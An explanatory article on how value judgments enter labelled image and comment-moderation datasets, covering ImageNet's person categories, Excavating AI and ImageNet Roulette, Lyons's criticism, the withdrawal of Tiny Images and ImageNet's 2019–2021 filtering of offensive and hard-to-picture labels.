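# Value judgments in the labels of image and content moderation datasets

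## How a labelled dataset is made and where judgments enter it

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items such as pictures or texts into categories. Photo services use classifiers to make albums searchable, and social platforms use them to decide which posts and comments to hide. To build one, developers collect a large set of examples and have people, called annotators, attach a category name, or label, to each. The examples and their labels form a labelled dataset. A learning procedure then finds patterns that connect the examples with the labels, so the developers do not write the sorting rules by hand.

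People choose the categories and apply them, so their opinions about what is decent, normal or harmful can affect the labels and, through them, what the classifier does. Much of the research on this concerns ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that once sorted people into 2,832 categories, and software that scores online comments for "toxicity", such as Google's Perspective API. Developers follow much the same steps for pictures as for comments. They choose categories, collect examples, have annotators label them, merge the annotators' answers, train a classifier and set the score at which it acts.

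### Choosing categories and collecting examples

ImageNet's creators chose their categories, such as "beekeeper", before searching for images. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and files each set under a broader concept. A fixed list of categories like this is called a label taxonomy. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how the creators then queried several image search engines for each concept, adding related search terms and translations to get more variety.

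For "beekeeper", the search engines returned mostly pictures of people with bees. The label also applies to a beekeeper eating breakfast, but a search engine would rarely return that picture, and Yang and colleagues concede that an annotator could hardly have recognised the person as a beekeeper. So even for a plain occupational label, the images tend to show a stereotype of the job.

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) set out to measure how common personal attacks were among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Their taxonomy had two categories, attack and not an attack. Attacks made up only about 1% of a random sample, too few to train on, so the researchers added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block. About 17% of the added comments were attacks. Two thirds of the 115,737 comments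 in the finished dataset came from these blocked users. The administrators' judgments about who had misbehaved therefore influenced which comments were in the dataset before annotators labelled them.

Sociologists studied the effects of category lists long before ImageNet. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, argue that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". For example, they say that a school that sorts pupils by standardised tests makes some skills visible and hides others. They consider this unavoidable and call it "not bad, but dangerous". Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, apply the argument to image datasets. A gender classification with only two categories has no place for non-binary people, and a dataset that borrows its categories inherits the faults of their source.

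### Labels and ground truth

Only about one search result in ten matched the query, so ImageNet's creators hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check the pictures. Each worker received a concept, its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a page of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that showed the concept. A picture entered the dataset once enough workers agreed, and concepts that were harder to picture needed more agreement. According to Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part, on the assumption that they would all understand the concepts alike. Workers could reject a picture but not a category. Yang and colleagues suspect that people tend to say "yes" when asked whether a picture contains something, which would let weak matches through.

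Wulczyn and colleagues asked the Wikipedia annotators, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. At least ten annotators then judged each comment. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Ten annotators' answers have to be combined into one label. Under majority rule, a comment that seven of ten annotators call an attack gets the same label as one that all ten do. The alternative is to store the fraction, 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both and found that classifiers trained on fractions did better, even at predicting the majority's verdict, so majority rule had discarded useful information about disagreement. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, also supported a later and much larger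 collection, Civil Comments, which contains 1.8 million comments. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) describes that collection's labels as fractions too, drawn from ten annotators for most comments and more than a hundred for some.

Developers call the merged answer the ground truth, whatever method produced it. The phrase came from remote sensing, where it meant measurements taken at ground level rather than from an image captured far above. In a labelled dataset it usually means a vote or an average. Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth is a human construction, and one of their examples is a much-used dataset of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous. Its source was a field guide that also listed species of unknown edibility, which the dataset's maker grouped with the poisonous ones. That choice is sensible for people deciding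 whether to eat a mushroom, but it is also a judgment about which mistake is worse. Later users cannot undo it because no record survives of which species were doubtful. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) likewise describes ground truth as the product of a chain of often invisible choices that begins before annotation.

All datasets involve choices, but that does not make all labels equally open to dispute. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of labelling task. For recognising objects or handwritten digits, it may be reasonable to assume a single truth that annotators approximate, some better than others. When annotators disagree over toxicity, they may have different but coherent readings of the same comment, and none of them is necessarily mistaken.

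### Training, accuracy and thresholds

In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen explain training using the example of apples and oranges. A developer collects thousands of labelled pictures of each fruit and feeds them to a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. For each picture, the program produces a score for "apple" and a score for "orange". The training procedure compares the scores with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. The developer then tests the program on labelled pictures that were not used in training.

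"Accuracy" is the share of those test pictures on which the output matches the label. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this the label-matching conception of accuracy, under which a model is 100% accurate if and only if its outputs match every label in the test set. If the labels record opinions, a highly accurate model reproduces those opinions well. Wulczyn and colleagues explicitly treated their classifier as a stand-in for the crowd and found it about as good as the pooled answers of three annotators.

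Accuracy also depends on the list of categories. Högberg and colleagues give an example far from any moral dispute. A model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74% accuracy. The investigators then regrouped the same pixels into five broader classes, and a newly trained model reached 92%. Neither figure is the true one, and which to prefer depends on whether the people choosing a landing site for a rover need the finer distinctions.

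A trained classifier usually gives each item a score. The Wikipedia model gives each comment a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a comment counts as an attack. Any threshold will miss some attacks and flag some harmless comments. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags. If a site receives 80 harmless comments and 20 attacks, and the classifier flags 4 of the harmless comments, its false positive rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%, because the calculation leaves out the attacks.

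Wulczyn and colleagues set their threshold at 0.425, which gave a false positive rate of 0.34%. Because attacks are rare, even that low rate means that more than a third of the flagged comments would be harmless in the annotators' judgment. Among 10,000 randomly chosen comments, annotators would find about 90 attacks. The classifier would catch about 57 of them, miss 33, and flag about 34 of the 9,910 harmless comments. The researchers chose this threshold because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, which suits people who want to count attacks. An administrator who wants to block commenters would need to consider the two kinds of error separately. The choice of threshold also matters to auditors. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, warn that when researchers test a classifier for bias at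 one threshold, picking another "can drastically change results".

### A beekeeper, a loser and a toxic comment

Judgments enter at every step, but they affect some labels more than others. "Beekeeper" is mostly descriptive, because two annotators who disagree about a photograph could in principle ask the person in it whether they keep bees.

ImageNet also had a category for "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", in which Crawford and Paglen found a photograph of a child wearing sunglasses. Asking the child would not settle whether the label was correct, because calling someone a loser means judging that their life falls short of a standard of success. The annotator supplies that standard, and the photograph shows neither the child's life nor any failure. Crawford and Paglen observe that nouns range from descriptive to judgmental, and that ImageNet treated them all alike.

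The label "toxic" both describes a comment, since anyone can see an insult in the text, and condemns it. Philosophers call a concept that does both "thick". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts thick concepts, such as courageous or murder, with purely descriptive ones, such as red or water, and with "thin" ones, such as good or wrong, which evaluate but describe little. Borkan and colleagues use "rude", a standard example of a thick concept, in their definition of toxicity, and in the same sentence they call toxicity "inherently complex and subjective".

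An old philosophical dispute about words like "rude" bears on how far a written definition can guide annotators. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. R. M. Hare replied that a person who rejects the attitude behind a word can describe the same behaviour in neutral terms without condemning it. John McDowell argued that someone with no grasp of the outlook behind a word like "chaste" could not predict which new cases its users would apply it to, so no list of neutral features could replace the word. If Foot is right, a careful definition might give annotators most of the guidance they need, though they would still have to agree on what shows a lack of respect. On McDowell's view, written instructions will always leave some cases unsettled, and annotators will have to decide those by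 their own sense of what is offensive.

A category is value-laden if defining or applying it requires a judgment about what is good, decent, normal or harmful. Examples include "loser" and "toxic". "Beekeeper" is not value-laden, even though someone had to decide to include it in the list of categories.

### Three problems with different cures

Critics and defenders of a dataset often talk past each other because three separate faults go by the name of "bias".

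The simplest problem is a wrong label, where the annotator selected a picture that does not show the object named. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten test sets, and counts 2,916 errors in the ImageNet validation set, about 6% of it. In ImageNet, at least, these errors had little effect on comparisons between models, whose ranking stayed the same after the researchers removed or corrected the bad labels.

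An unrepresentative sample is a different fault, because every label in it may be correct. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that most pictures in ImageNet's widely used 1,000-category subset come from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on them perform poorly on pictures from other places. The remaining fault is a category that carries a judgment that the people it is applied to, or others affected by the result, have reason to reject.

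A company might tag portraits with labels that include "beekeeper" and "loser". If an annotator mistakes a masked fencer for a beekeeper, a second look can correct the label. If the program misses beekeepers in ordinary clothes because all those in the collection wear white suits, the company can improve it by adding more varied pictures. For "loser", the company could likewise hire more careful annotators, collect a million portraits from every country, and train the annotators until they never disagree. The program could then predict very accurately whom these annotators would call a loser on sight, but it would be reproducing their insult and would be no closer to a fact about the people in the portraits.

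Tal describes a medical case in which more data would not have helped, for a related reason. In the 1990s a team trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The deaths were recorded correctly, but doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they survived more often. The labels therefore showed how patients fared under unequal treatment, while the doctors wanted to know who was in most danger. More records from the same hospital would have repeated the pattern. The case involved no moral judgment about asthma, but as with value-laden categories, the problem was in what the labels stood for, and collecting more of them would not have fixed it.

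Agreement among annotators does not rule out such a fault either. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They found that teams rely on agreement as their main sign of quality, although annotators who agree may share the same mistaken assumption. They separate five sources of trouble: annotators who do not follow the instructions, instructions that are incomplete, examples that contain too little information, answers that depend on personal values, and annotators who are the wrong people to ask. As an example of confusing these sources, they cite a 2025 study of managers who took widespread disagreement for carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of workers, when the more likely cause was an unclear or impossible task.

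When annotators' answers depend on values, Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions or a revised set of categories. Better instructions can help somewhat with "toxic", because part of its meaning describes behaviour that annotators can learn to spot. The only solution for "loser" as a label for photographs is to remove the category, because instructions can improve it very little.

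## How ImageNet came to sort people into 2,832 categories

The Princeton and Stanford computer scientists who built ImageNet were mainly interested in objects and wanted a large stock of pictures for as many English nouns as possible. Fei-Fei Li, one of the creators, said the idea was to "map out the entire world of objects". The full collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Many English nouns are words for people, so 2,832 of the categories were too, and they held nearly 1.2 million pictures, about 8.3% of the total. Their labels included "trumpeter" and "cheerleader", but also "hypocrite", "bad person" and racial slurs.

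ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people came from WordNet, a lexical database whose compilers did not have photographs in mind. Later steps in building ImageNet might have exposed the unsuitable categories, but instead filled them with pictures.

### A dictionary's words as picture labels

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling WordNet by hand in 1985, giving each set of synonyms, or synset, a short definition. The ImageNet team took thousands of categories from WordNet, already defined and arranged in a hierarchy. ImageNet's person subtree is the part of that hierarchy under "person". Yang and colleagues note that the makers of several other image datasets also drew on WordNet.

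ImageNet's creators took words from WordNet, a lexical database, and used them to label photographs. A dictionary ought to contain insults, because readers need to be able to look them up. Its entry for "loser" records that English speakers call some people losers, without calling anyone a loser itself. When the same word labels a photograph, it describes the person in the picture.

In 2009, ImageNet's creators tried to exclude offensive categories by removing every synset whose definition contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This filter caught only what WordNet's compilers had marked, so it missed slurs without a warning and entries that had an offensive word among their synonyms. It also missed "failure", which is an insult but not a slur, and "orphan", an ordinary word that may still hurt when a stranger attaches it to a child's picture. A decade later,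 the team reviewed the person subtree and flagged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories as offensive or sensitive.

The arrangement of the categories also implied value judgments. Crawford and Paglen found "hermaphrodite", a word now widely considered offensive when applied to people, under "bisexual", which was under "sensualist". They compare this with the Library of Congress, which catalogued books on gay and lesbian themes under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until a campaign by librarians brought a change in 1972.

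### How the pictures were chosen

ImageNet's software downloaded more than 160 million candidate images through search engines, which in 2009 relied mostly on captions and tags because they could not analyse the content of pictures well. A caption is usually good evidence that a picture shows a dogsled, but much weaker evidence that it shows a snob, because the caption may reflect only a joke or a grudge. One ImageNet picture labelled "Bolshevik" was a photomontage of Barack Obama in a Nazi uniform. It probably got that label because somebody had captioned it to make a political point.

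Search engines also favoured the most distinctive pictures. Yang and colleagues note that a photograph often cannot show whether someone comes from the Bahamas, but a search for "Bahamian" returned people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Pictures of "mother" mainly showed women holding children. An earlier study they cite found that image searches for occupations exaggerated the real imbalance between men and women.

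The crowdworkers' checks worked well for a category such as "Burmese cat", because a picture shows whether the label is right. A picture doesn't show whether someone is a philanthropist, and workers could not reject the category itself. The stricter agreement rule for concepts that were hard to picture left fewer images in those categories. But a category stayed in the dataset as long as some of its images passed, and with so many candidates, some were likely to.

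Workers' tendency to answer "yes" made this even more likely, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that people say yes more readily when a picture fits a stereotype. For "Bahamian", workers could again agree on the pictures with costumes, so the agreement that was supposed to guarantee quality helped to select the stereotype.

The oddest case is "ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times. No photographs of such people exist, so the search engines returned mostly pictures of ancient artefacts. Workers approved them, in some cases apparently without reading the definition. Yang and colleagues later trained a classifier on 143 of the person categories that they considered inoffensive. It correctly classified 55.9% of the test pictures overall and 89% of those labelled "ancient", because pictures of old objects are easy to tell apart from pictures of living people.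 A classifier can therefore score well on a category because its pictures have something in common, even if they don't depict what the word means.

### "Excavating AI"

The person categories were public for a decade before they attracted much attention. That changed in September 2019, when Crawford, a media scholar, and Paglen, an artist, opened the exhibition *Training Humans* at the Fondazione Prada in Milan and published "Excavating AI" online to accompany it. They had spent two years studying hundreds of image collections, and they examined ImageNet's hierarchy, categories and individual pictures.

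Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's essay "Excavating AI" counted 2,833 categories of people, one more than the ImageNet team. The largest was "gal", with 1,664 pictures, followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer". "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" had separate categories, although a photograph of a person's face can't show their academic rank. A pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob", a young woman on a beach towel "kleptomaniac", and a man eating a sandwich "selfish person".

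As with "loser", more careful annotators would not have fixed the label "kleptomaniac", because a photograph can show a theft but not the compulsion behind it. Crawford and Paglen connect such labels with physiognomy, the discredited belief that a person's face and body reveal their character. Nineteenth-century criminologists used physiognomy to identify supposed criminal types.

They also argue that training a classifier on these pictures assumes that every concept has a visible essence. This goes too far, because a learning procedure needs only some regularity in the pictures, whatever its source. The classifier that did so well on "ancient" found one even though none of the pictures showed an ancient person. There is still a practical danger that a developer who sees good test results for "kleptomaniac" might conclude that kleptomania is visible in a face.

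Crawford and Paglen's broadest claim is that there is no "neutral," "natural," or "apolitical" vantage point from which to build training data. They conclude that deleting offensive terms or balancing the sample by skin colour is no easy fix. It is hard to dispute that somebody has to decide which kinds of people get a category, and the pictures of Bahamians show that even a harmless word can get a distorted set of images.

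But the essay's most memorable examples come from one end of what Crawford and Paglen call a "sliding spectrum", with "trumpeter" and "tennis player" at the other end, so those examples cannot show that every label for a person does harm. Yang and colleagues accept that an inoffensive word may still be wrong to infer from a photograph, and they want people to judge each use separately. They suggest that a system that identifies swimmers to keep them safe might be justified. Choosing to watch for swimmers is still a value judgment, since it reflects a concern about drowning, but few swimmers would have reason to reject the label.

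### ImageNet Roulette

Few people would have browsed the person subtree, so Crawford and Paglen had a classifier trained on it and invited the public to upload photographs. Leif Ryge of Paglen's studio wrote the software, which used only the person categories, excluding proper nouns. The software passed any faces it detected in a photograph to the classifier, then returned the photograph with a box around each face and the classifier's label. If it detected no faces, it classified the whole scene.

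An exhibition version had opened in March 2019. The website followed in mid-September and closed on 27 September, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), a study of how ordinary users find faults in software. Paglen said the site drew more than a million visits a day while it was open. According to Axios' *The world through AI's eye*, some people were labeled "woman" or "person", one was labeled "microeconomist", and an Axios journalist was labeled "flibbertigibbet". Others received racist labels. The Art Newspaper reproduced a post by a Black user who wrote that every picture he uploaded of himself returned only words for his race, two of them long out of date.

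Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project a "provocation" and writes that it lets the training set "speak for itself". This is partly true, because the labels came from ImageNet, but the artists chose to train the software on the person categories alone, while most researchers used ImageNet to recognise objects. The software also matched each face with the closest label on its list, so it could label someone a microeconomist even if their photograph gave no clue to their occupation. The website was a good way to show what the list contained, but it could not show how often a typical user would get an insult, or whether some groups got more insults than others, because the public saw only the results that users chose to share.

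Some AI experts complained to Axios or elsewhere that the demonstration gave a false impression of the dataset, and they had a point about how people used it. People who refer to "ImageNet" usually mean the 1,000-category version, which has about 1.4 million images and was used for an annual competition. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won that competition with a neural network, which many regard as a turning point for AI. Only three of the 1,000 categories are of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A model trained on this version therefore can't label anyone a "loser". Crawford and Paglen write that image datasets were used in many commercial systems, but they give no example of a product that used ImageNet's person categories.

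The smaller version still contains many people, most of them in pictures of something else. Prabhu and Birhane used face-analysis software to estimate that it shows between 101,070 and 132,201 people, depending on the program. They also confirmed by hand that about 60 pictures, in categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt", were pornographic, voyeuristic or taken up women's skirts. The objection is to the pictures, which the women had not agreed to, rather than to the category names. Prabhu and Birhane could easily identify some of the women with face-search websites.

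It is also unclear how much ImageNet Roulette changed the dataset. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* credits the project and the attention it drew with the removal of about 600,000 images, which the ImageNet team announced on 17 September 2019, while the website was spreading on social media. But Yang and colleagues date the start of their review to September 2018, and they had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, before either version of Roulette opened. The publicity may have affected when they announced their findings, but it cannot have prompted the review. "Excavating AI" also thanks Olga Russakovsky, one of the ImageNet researchers, in its acknowledgements, so the two groups had been in contact.

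### Lyons's criticism

The most detailed published criticism of "Excavating AI" concerns JAFFE, a dataset much smaller than ImageNet, with 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen used it to explain how to analyse a dataset. Michael Lyons, who created JAFFE with two colleagues in 1996, had not known that they would write about or exhibit the photographs.

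Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, objects first to the exhibition. The women pictured had agreed to the use of their faces in non-commercial scientific research. Visitors and journalists photographed the display, the pictures spread online, and a photo agency offered for sale one in which a volunteer was clearly recognisable. The Fondazione Prada told Lyons that the exhibition counted as non-commercial scientific research, which he considers untenable, partly because visitors had to buy tickets. Crawford had told an interviewer that people who recognised themselves could have their picture taken down, but Lyons answers that consent has to come beforehand. "Excavating AI" itself criticises dataset makers for using people's photographs without their knowledge, so the charge of a double standard is hard to answer.

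Lyons also accuses the essay of treating very different collections as alike. Researchers took the JAFFE photographs in a laboratory, with the volunteers' consent and for a particular experiment, whereas ImageNet's creators gathered theirs in bulk from the internet. Lyons (2021) disputes the essay's account of JAFFE almost sentence by sentence in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*. Crawford and Paglen had written that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumed a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true feelings. According to Lyons, the purpose was to test a mathematical model of how people perceive faces. Sixty Japanese women rated each picture for six expressions, and a file supplied with the pictures warned that no expression was purely one emotion. The raters saw fear as the strongest expression in only a quarter of the pictures meant to show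 fear. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one pose as anger.

This is a convincing defence of what JAFFE's creators intended, but a less convincing one of how the dataset was later used. Computer scientists adopted JAFFE as a standard test for programs that classify expressions, and Lyons co-authored an early paper that used it this way. He concedes that users who skipped the documentation might mistake the names of the poses for the women's emotions. Much the same had happened to WordNet. Its compilers recorded how people use words, and ImageNet later used its entries to label pictures of strangers.

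Lyons sympathises with Crawford and Paglen's aims, credits them with making ImageNet's "bizarre and demeaning labels" widely known, and agrees that some datasets rest on questionable assumptions. His criticism undermines their account of JAFFE and their claim to ethical consistency, but it does not affect their evidence about the person subtree.

Crawford and Paglen replied to Lyons mostly indirectly. The journal *AI & Society* published their essay in June 2021, and its publisher opened an investigation after Lyons complained. Lyons (2021) writes in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist* that Paglen accused him on Twitter that September of harassment and of trying to shut down criticism of training data. *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021) records the outcome of the investigation. The editor removed a figure because of concerns about copyright and consent, and the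 sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose was also removed. The correction does not answer Lyons's other objections.

### Tiny Images and the "WordNet effect"

Other datasets besides ImageNet took their categories from WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane use the term "WordNet effect" for the spread of WordNet's faults to the image collections built on it. In Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures, they found at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that the ImageNet team had flagged, including "bad person", "orphan" and "mamma's boy".

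They found worse labels in 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University had introduced in 2006. It contained 79.3 million pictures in about 76,000 categories, and its creators had estimated that 23% of the pictures, or roughly 18 million, showed people. Software had taken the nouns from WordNet and collected the pictures. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the N-word, and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Calling an identifiable stranger a child molester accuses them of a crime, which is a different kind of wrong from calling them a loser.

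ImageNet's creators paid tens of thousands of people to check its pictures, which made the collection much cleaner. But offensive categories survived because this checking did not change the category names. Reading the 2,832 names would have taken far less labour than checking 160 million images, and would have found most of the slurs.

The technology news site The Register alerted MIT to Prabhu and Birhane's findings, and at the end of June 2020 the creators of Tiny Images withdrew it, apologised and asked other researchers to delete their copies. Prabhu and Birhane had recommended removing the offensive categories, as the ImageNet team planned to do, but the creators decided that this would not be enough. In Futurism, Robitzki quotes one of them, Antonio Torralba, as admitting that "we should have manually screened them". But in a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), the creators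 explained that the 32-by-32-pixel images were so small that people could have difficulty recognising what was in them, so even manual inspection could not guarantee finding every offensive image. By the same reasoning, nobody could have reliably checked the labels when the dataset was new, and by 2020 researchers had been training programs on it for more than a decade.

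## What ImageNet removed, what it kept and who uses the repaired version

ImageNet's team tried to separate the acceptable categories of people from the rest, rather than withdraw the whole dataset as the creators of Tiny Images had done with theirs. Yang and colleagues announced their findings in September 2019, published them in 2020 and released a repaired dataset in March 2021. Only 158 of the 2,832 categories of people remain in the repaired version. The slurs are gone, but some odd labels and many troubling pictures are still there. Most developers whose choices are on record have kept using older versions.

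### Two filters

The team first looked for words that were unsuitable as labels. Twelve graduate students from four countries, all in the team's department, received sheets listing each category with its WordNet definition. They marked each category 0 if it was offensive, 1 if sensitive and 2 if safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Words counted as sensitive if they could hurt someone when applied inappropriately. These included any classification by ethnicity, nationality, politics, religion, sex or sexual orientation, and any word with negative connotations, such as "thief" or "underling". The students had to read the definitions because some words have several meanings. For example, "lightweight" was safe when it meant a wrestler but unsafe when it meant a person of little significance.

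The procedure favoured removal. Every category started at 0, so a student had to change the mark to keep it, and the researchers told the students to mark a category as sensitive or offensive if they had any doubt. According to Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, the students marked 438 categories as offensive and 1,155 as sensitive. These 1,593 unsafe categories held 600,040 pictures. They included "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "taxi dancer", while "vegetarian" and "policyholder" passed.

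This filter replaced one set of value judgments with those of twelve students at one American university, who decided which words might hurt people anywhere. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let visitors to the ImageNet website report more categories.

The researchers told the students to ignore whether a photograph could show what a word meant, because a second filter dealt with that. This filter used imageability, which psychologists define as "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". Crowdworkers read the 1,239 remaining words with their definitions and rated how easily they could picture each one, from 1 for "very hard" to 5 for "very easy". The researchers gave "swimmer" as an example of a 5 and "liar" of a 1.

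To catch careless workers, the researchers included ten test words they thought obviously deserved a 5, such as "nurse", and ten they thought obviously deserved a 1, such as "delegate". They calculated the root-mean-square error of each worker's ratings on these words and discarded all of a worker's ratings if the error was 2 or more. Someone who gave every test word a 3 would have an error of exactly 2 and fail. For each category, the researchers collected ratings until the latest three were all close to the average of the earlier ones, which took 8.8 ratings on average.

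The median score was 2.60. After looking through the results, the team set the cut-off at 4, so "cashier" (4.20) stayed and "bookworm" (3.77) did not. The two filters together had this effect:

| | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Person subtree before the repair | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but with imageability below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe, with imageability of 4 or more | 158 | 133,697 |

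The imageability filter rejected 87% of the categories it covered, while the students rejected 56% of theirs. Yang and colleagues had planned to delete only the unsafe categories and to mark the hard-to-picture ones as unsuitable for training, but the 2021 release left out both groups. That removed 2,674 categories and reduced ImageNet from 21,841 to 19,167. The ImageNet (2021) team announced that it had removed 2,702, which does not match the files.

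According to the 2019 announcement, the team also collected imageability ratings for the sensitive categories, and 219 of the safe and sensitive categories together scored above 4. Only 158 safe categories scored 4 or more, so at least 61 sensitive ones must have scored above 4. The team removed those because the labels might harm people, even though raters found them easy to picture.

### "Daughter", "cotter" and "ancient"

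Imageability measures how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Makers of image datasets need to know whether a person looking at a photograph can tell that a word applies, and Yang and colleagues found words whose imageability scores did not reflect this. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although the only visible sign of either is that the person looks female. The researchers suspect that raters were thinking of their own daughters and sisters. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored only 1.70, probably because raters did not know the word, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

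Removing "cotter" does little harm, and Yang and colleagues see a benefit, since annotators are more likely to choose the wrong pictures for a word they don't know. Keeping "daughter" is a more serious mistake. Every woman and girl is somebody's daughter, so as a label for a photograph the word only sorts people by sex. The students' instructions gave "Woman" as an example of a sensitive category for that reason, but "daughter" passed both filters.

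The classifier that did so well on "ancient" was trained to test whether programs are better at learning categories that people can easily picture. The researchers chose 143 safe categories with at least 1,000 pictures each, trained a standard neural network on 700 pictures per category and tested it on 200 others. The network correctly classified 63.8% of the test pictures in categories with an imageability score of 4 or more, and 53.0% in the rest. Across all 143 categories, the correlation between imageability and accuracy was 0.23, so imageability accounts for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in accuracy.

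Random guessing among 143 categories would be right 0.7% of the time, so 53.0% accuracy is high for words that raters found hard to picture. It means that pictures in the same category had a lot in common. Some of the shared features may have been reasonable clues, such as equipment or a workplace, but others had little to do with the word, like the artefacts that gave "ancient" its 89% accuracy despite an imageability score of 2.5.

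Some of these categories were hard for the classifier to learn. "Conversational partner" scored 1.8 and its pictures did show people in conversation, but they varied so much that accuracy was only 20.5%. "Bridegroom" scored 5.0, but its accuracy was only 40%, mainly because ImageNet had two categories of that name with slightly different definitions, and the classifier confused them.

Developers therefore cannot rely on accuracy to decide which categories to keep. A classifier trained on ImageNet's pictures of "Bahamian" people in costume might do very well in tests, because the test pictures would come from the same searches, and still fail to recognise most Bahamians.

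### Gender, skin colour and age

Even an inoffensive category that is easy to picture can have unrepresentative pictures. To find out how common this was, Yang and colleagues took the 139 remaining categories that had at least 100 pictures and asked crowdworkers to annotate 100 from each. They started from the characteristics that US anti-discrimination law protects, such as religion, disability and age, and chose the three they thought a photograph could show. Workers recorded whether the people pictured looked male or female (or chose "unsure"), whether their skin was light, medium or dark, and which of four age groups they seemed to belong to.

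On average, workers chose "dark" for only 6.2% of a category's pictures. The categories with much higher percentages matched stereotypes, such as "rapper" at 66.4% and "basketball player" at 34.5%. "First lady" had 51.9% because most of its pictures were of Michelle Obama. Women were underrepresented overall, although some categories consisted mostly of women.

The team decided not to publish these annotations, although they would have let other researchers check whether a classifier makes more mistakes with women or dark-skinned people than with other people. Some annotations were bound to be wrong, and a person's appearance may not match their gender identity. A mistake of this kind could distress the person in the photograph.

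Instead, they designed a web tool that would return a balanced selection of pictures without revealing the annotations. Suppose "programmer" had 900 pictures of men and 100 of women, and a user asked for equal numbers. The tool would return 90 of each and leave out the other 820. It would hold back a tenth of the smaller group so that nobody could work out how annotators had classified a missing picture.

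Sharlach (2020) reports in *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* that men may make up about 90% of the programmers in ImageNet, compared with about 80% of programmers in the United States. A user could ask for the American proportions or for an even split. Kaiyu Yang told Sharlach that the team did not want to say which balance was correct. That is reasonable for people who supply data for many purposes, but it leaves the value judgment to the user.

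Yang and colleagues acknowledge that without the annotations, outsiders cannot measure a classifier's errors for each group. The tool was meant to partly make up for this, but the team does not seem to have released it. They do not mention it in their announcement of the 2021 dataset, and in August 2026 the project's web page still had only the paper and the 2019 announcement.

### What prompted the repair

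The ImageNet team had begun its review a year before Crawford and Paglen's exhibition opened in Milan, though The Art Newspaper's headline credited the removal to the "art project" and Ruiz pointed out that the team's statement appeared five days after the opening. One team member, Olga Russakovsky, was working on bias in image datasets even before the review. In *Making Smart Machines Fair*, published that May, McIntosh (2018) reported that Russakovsky and her Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan had received a university grant in February to find and correct bias in machine vision. They intended to begin by measuring cultural bias in the standard datasets.

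Russakovsky also received more than $800,000 from the US National Science Foundation in 2018 for work on bias in AI (Adarlo 2022, *Olga Russakovsky receives NSF award to address bias in computer vision*). The grant's abstract, reproduced on Grantome, does not name ImageNet, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge the grant as their funding. They submitted their paper in August 2019, a month before ImageNet Roulette spread online.

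Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, say the repair followed "academic criticism and public debate", and refer to work that includes "Excavating AI" and Prabhu and Birhane's study. The 2021 release did follow this criticism, but the team had designed and applied the filters before either work appeared. Crawford and Paglen thank both Narayanan and Russakovsky, so private conversations may have had some influence, but Crawford and Paglen do not say when those conversations happened or what they covered. The publicity may also have made the repair harder to abandon.

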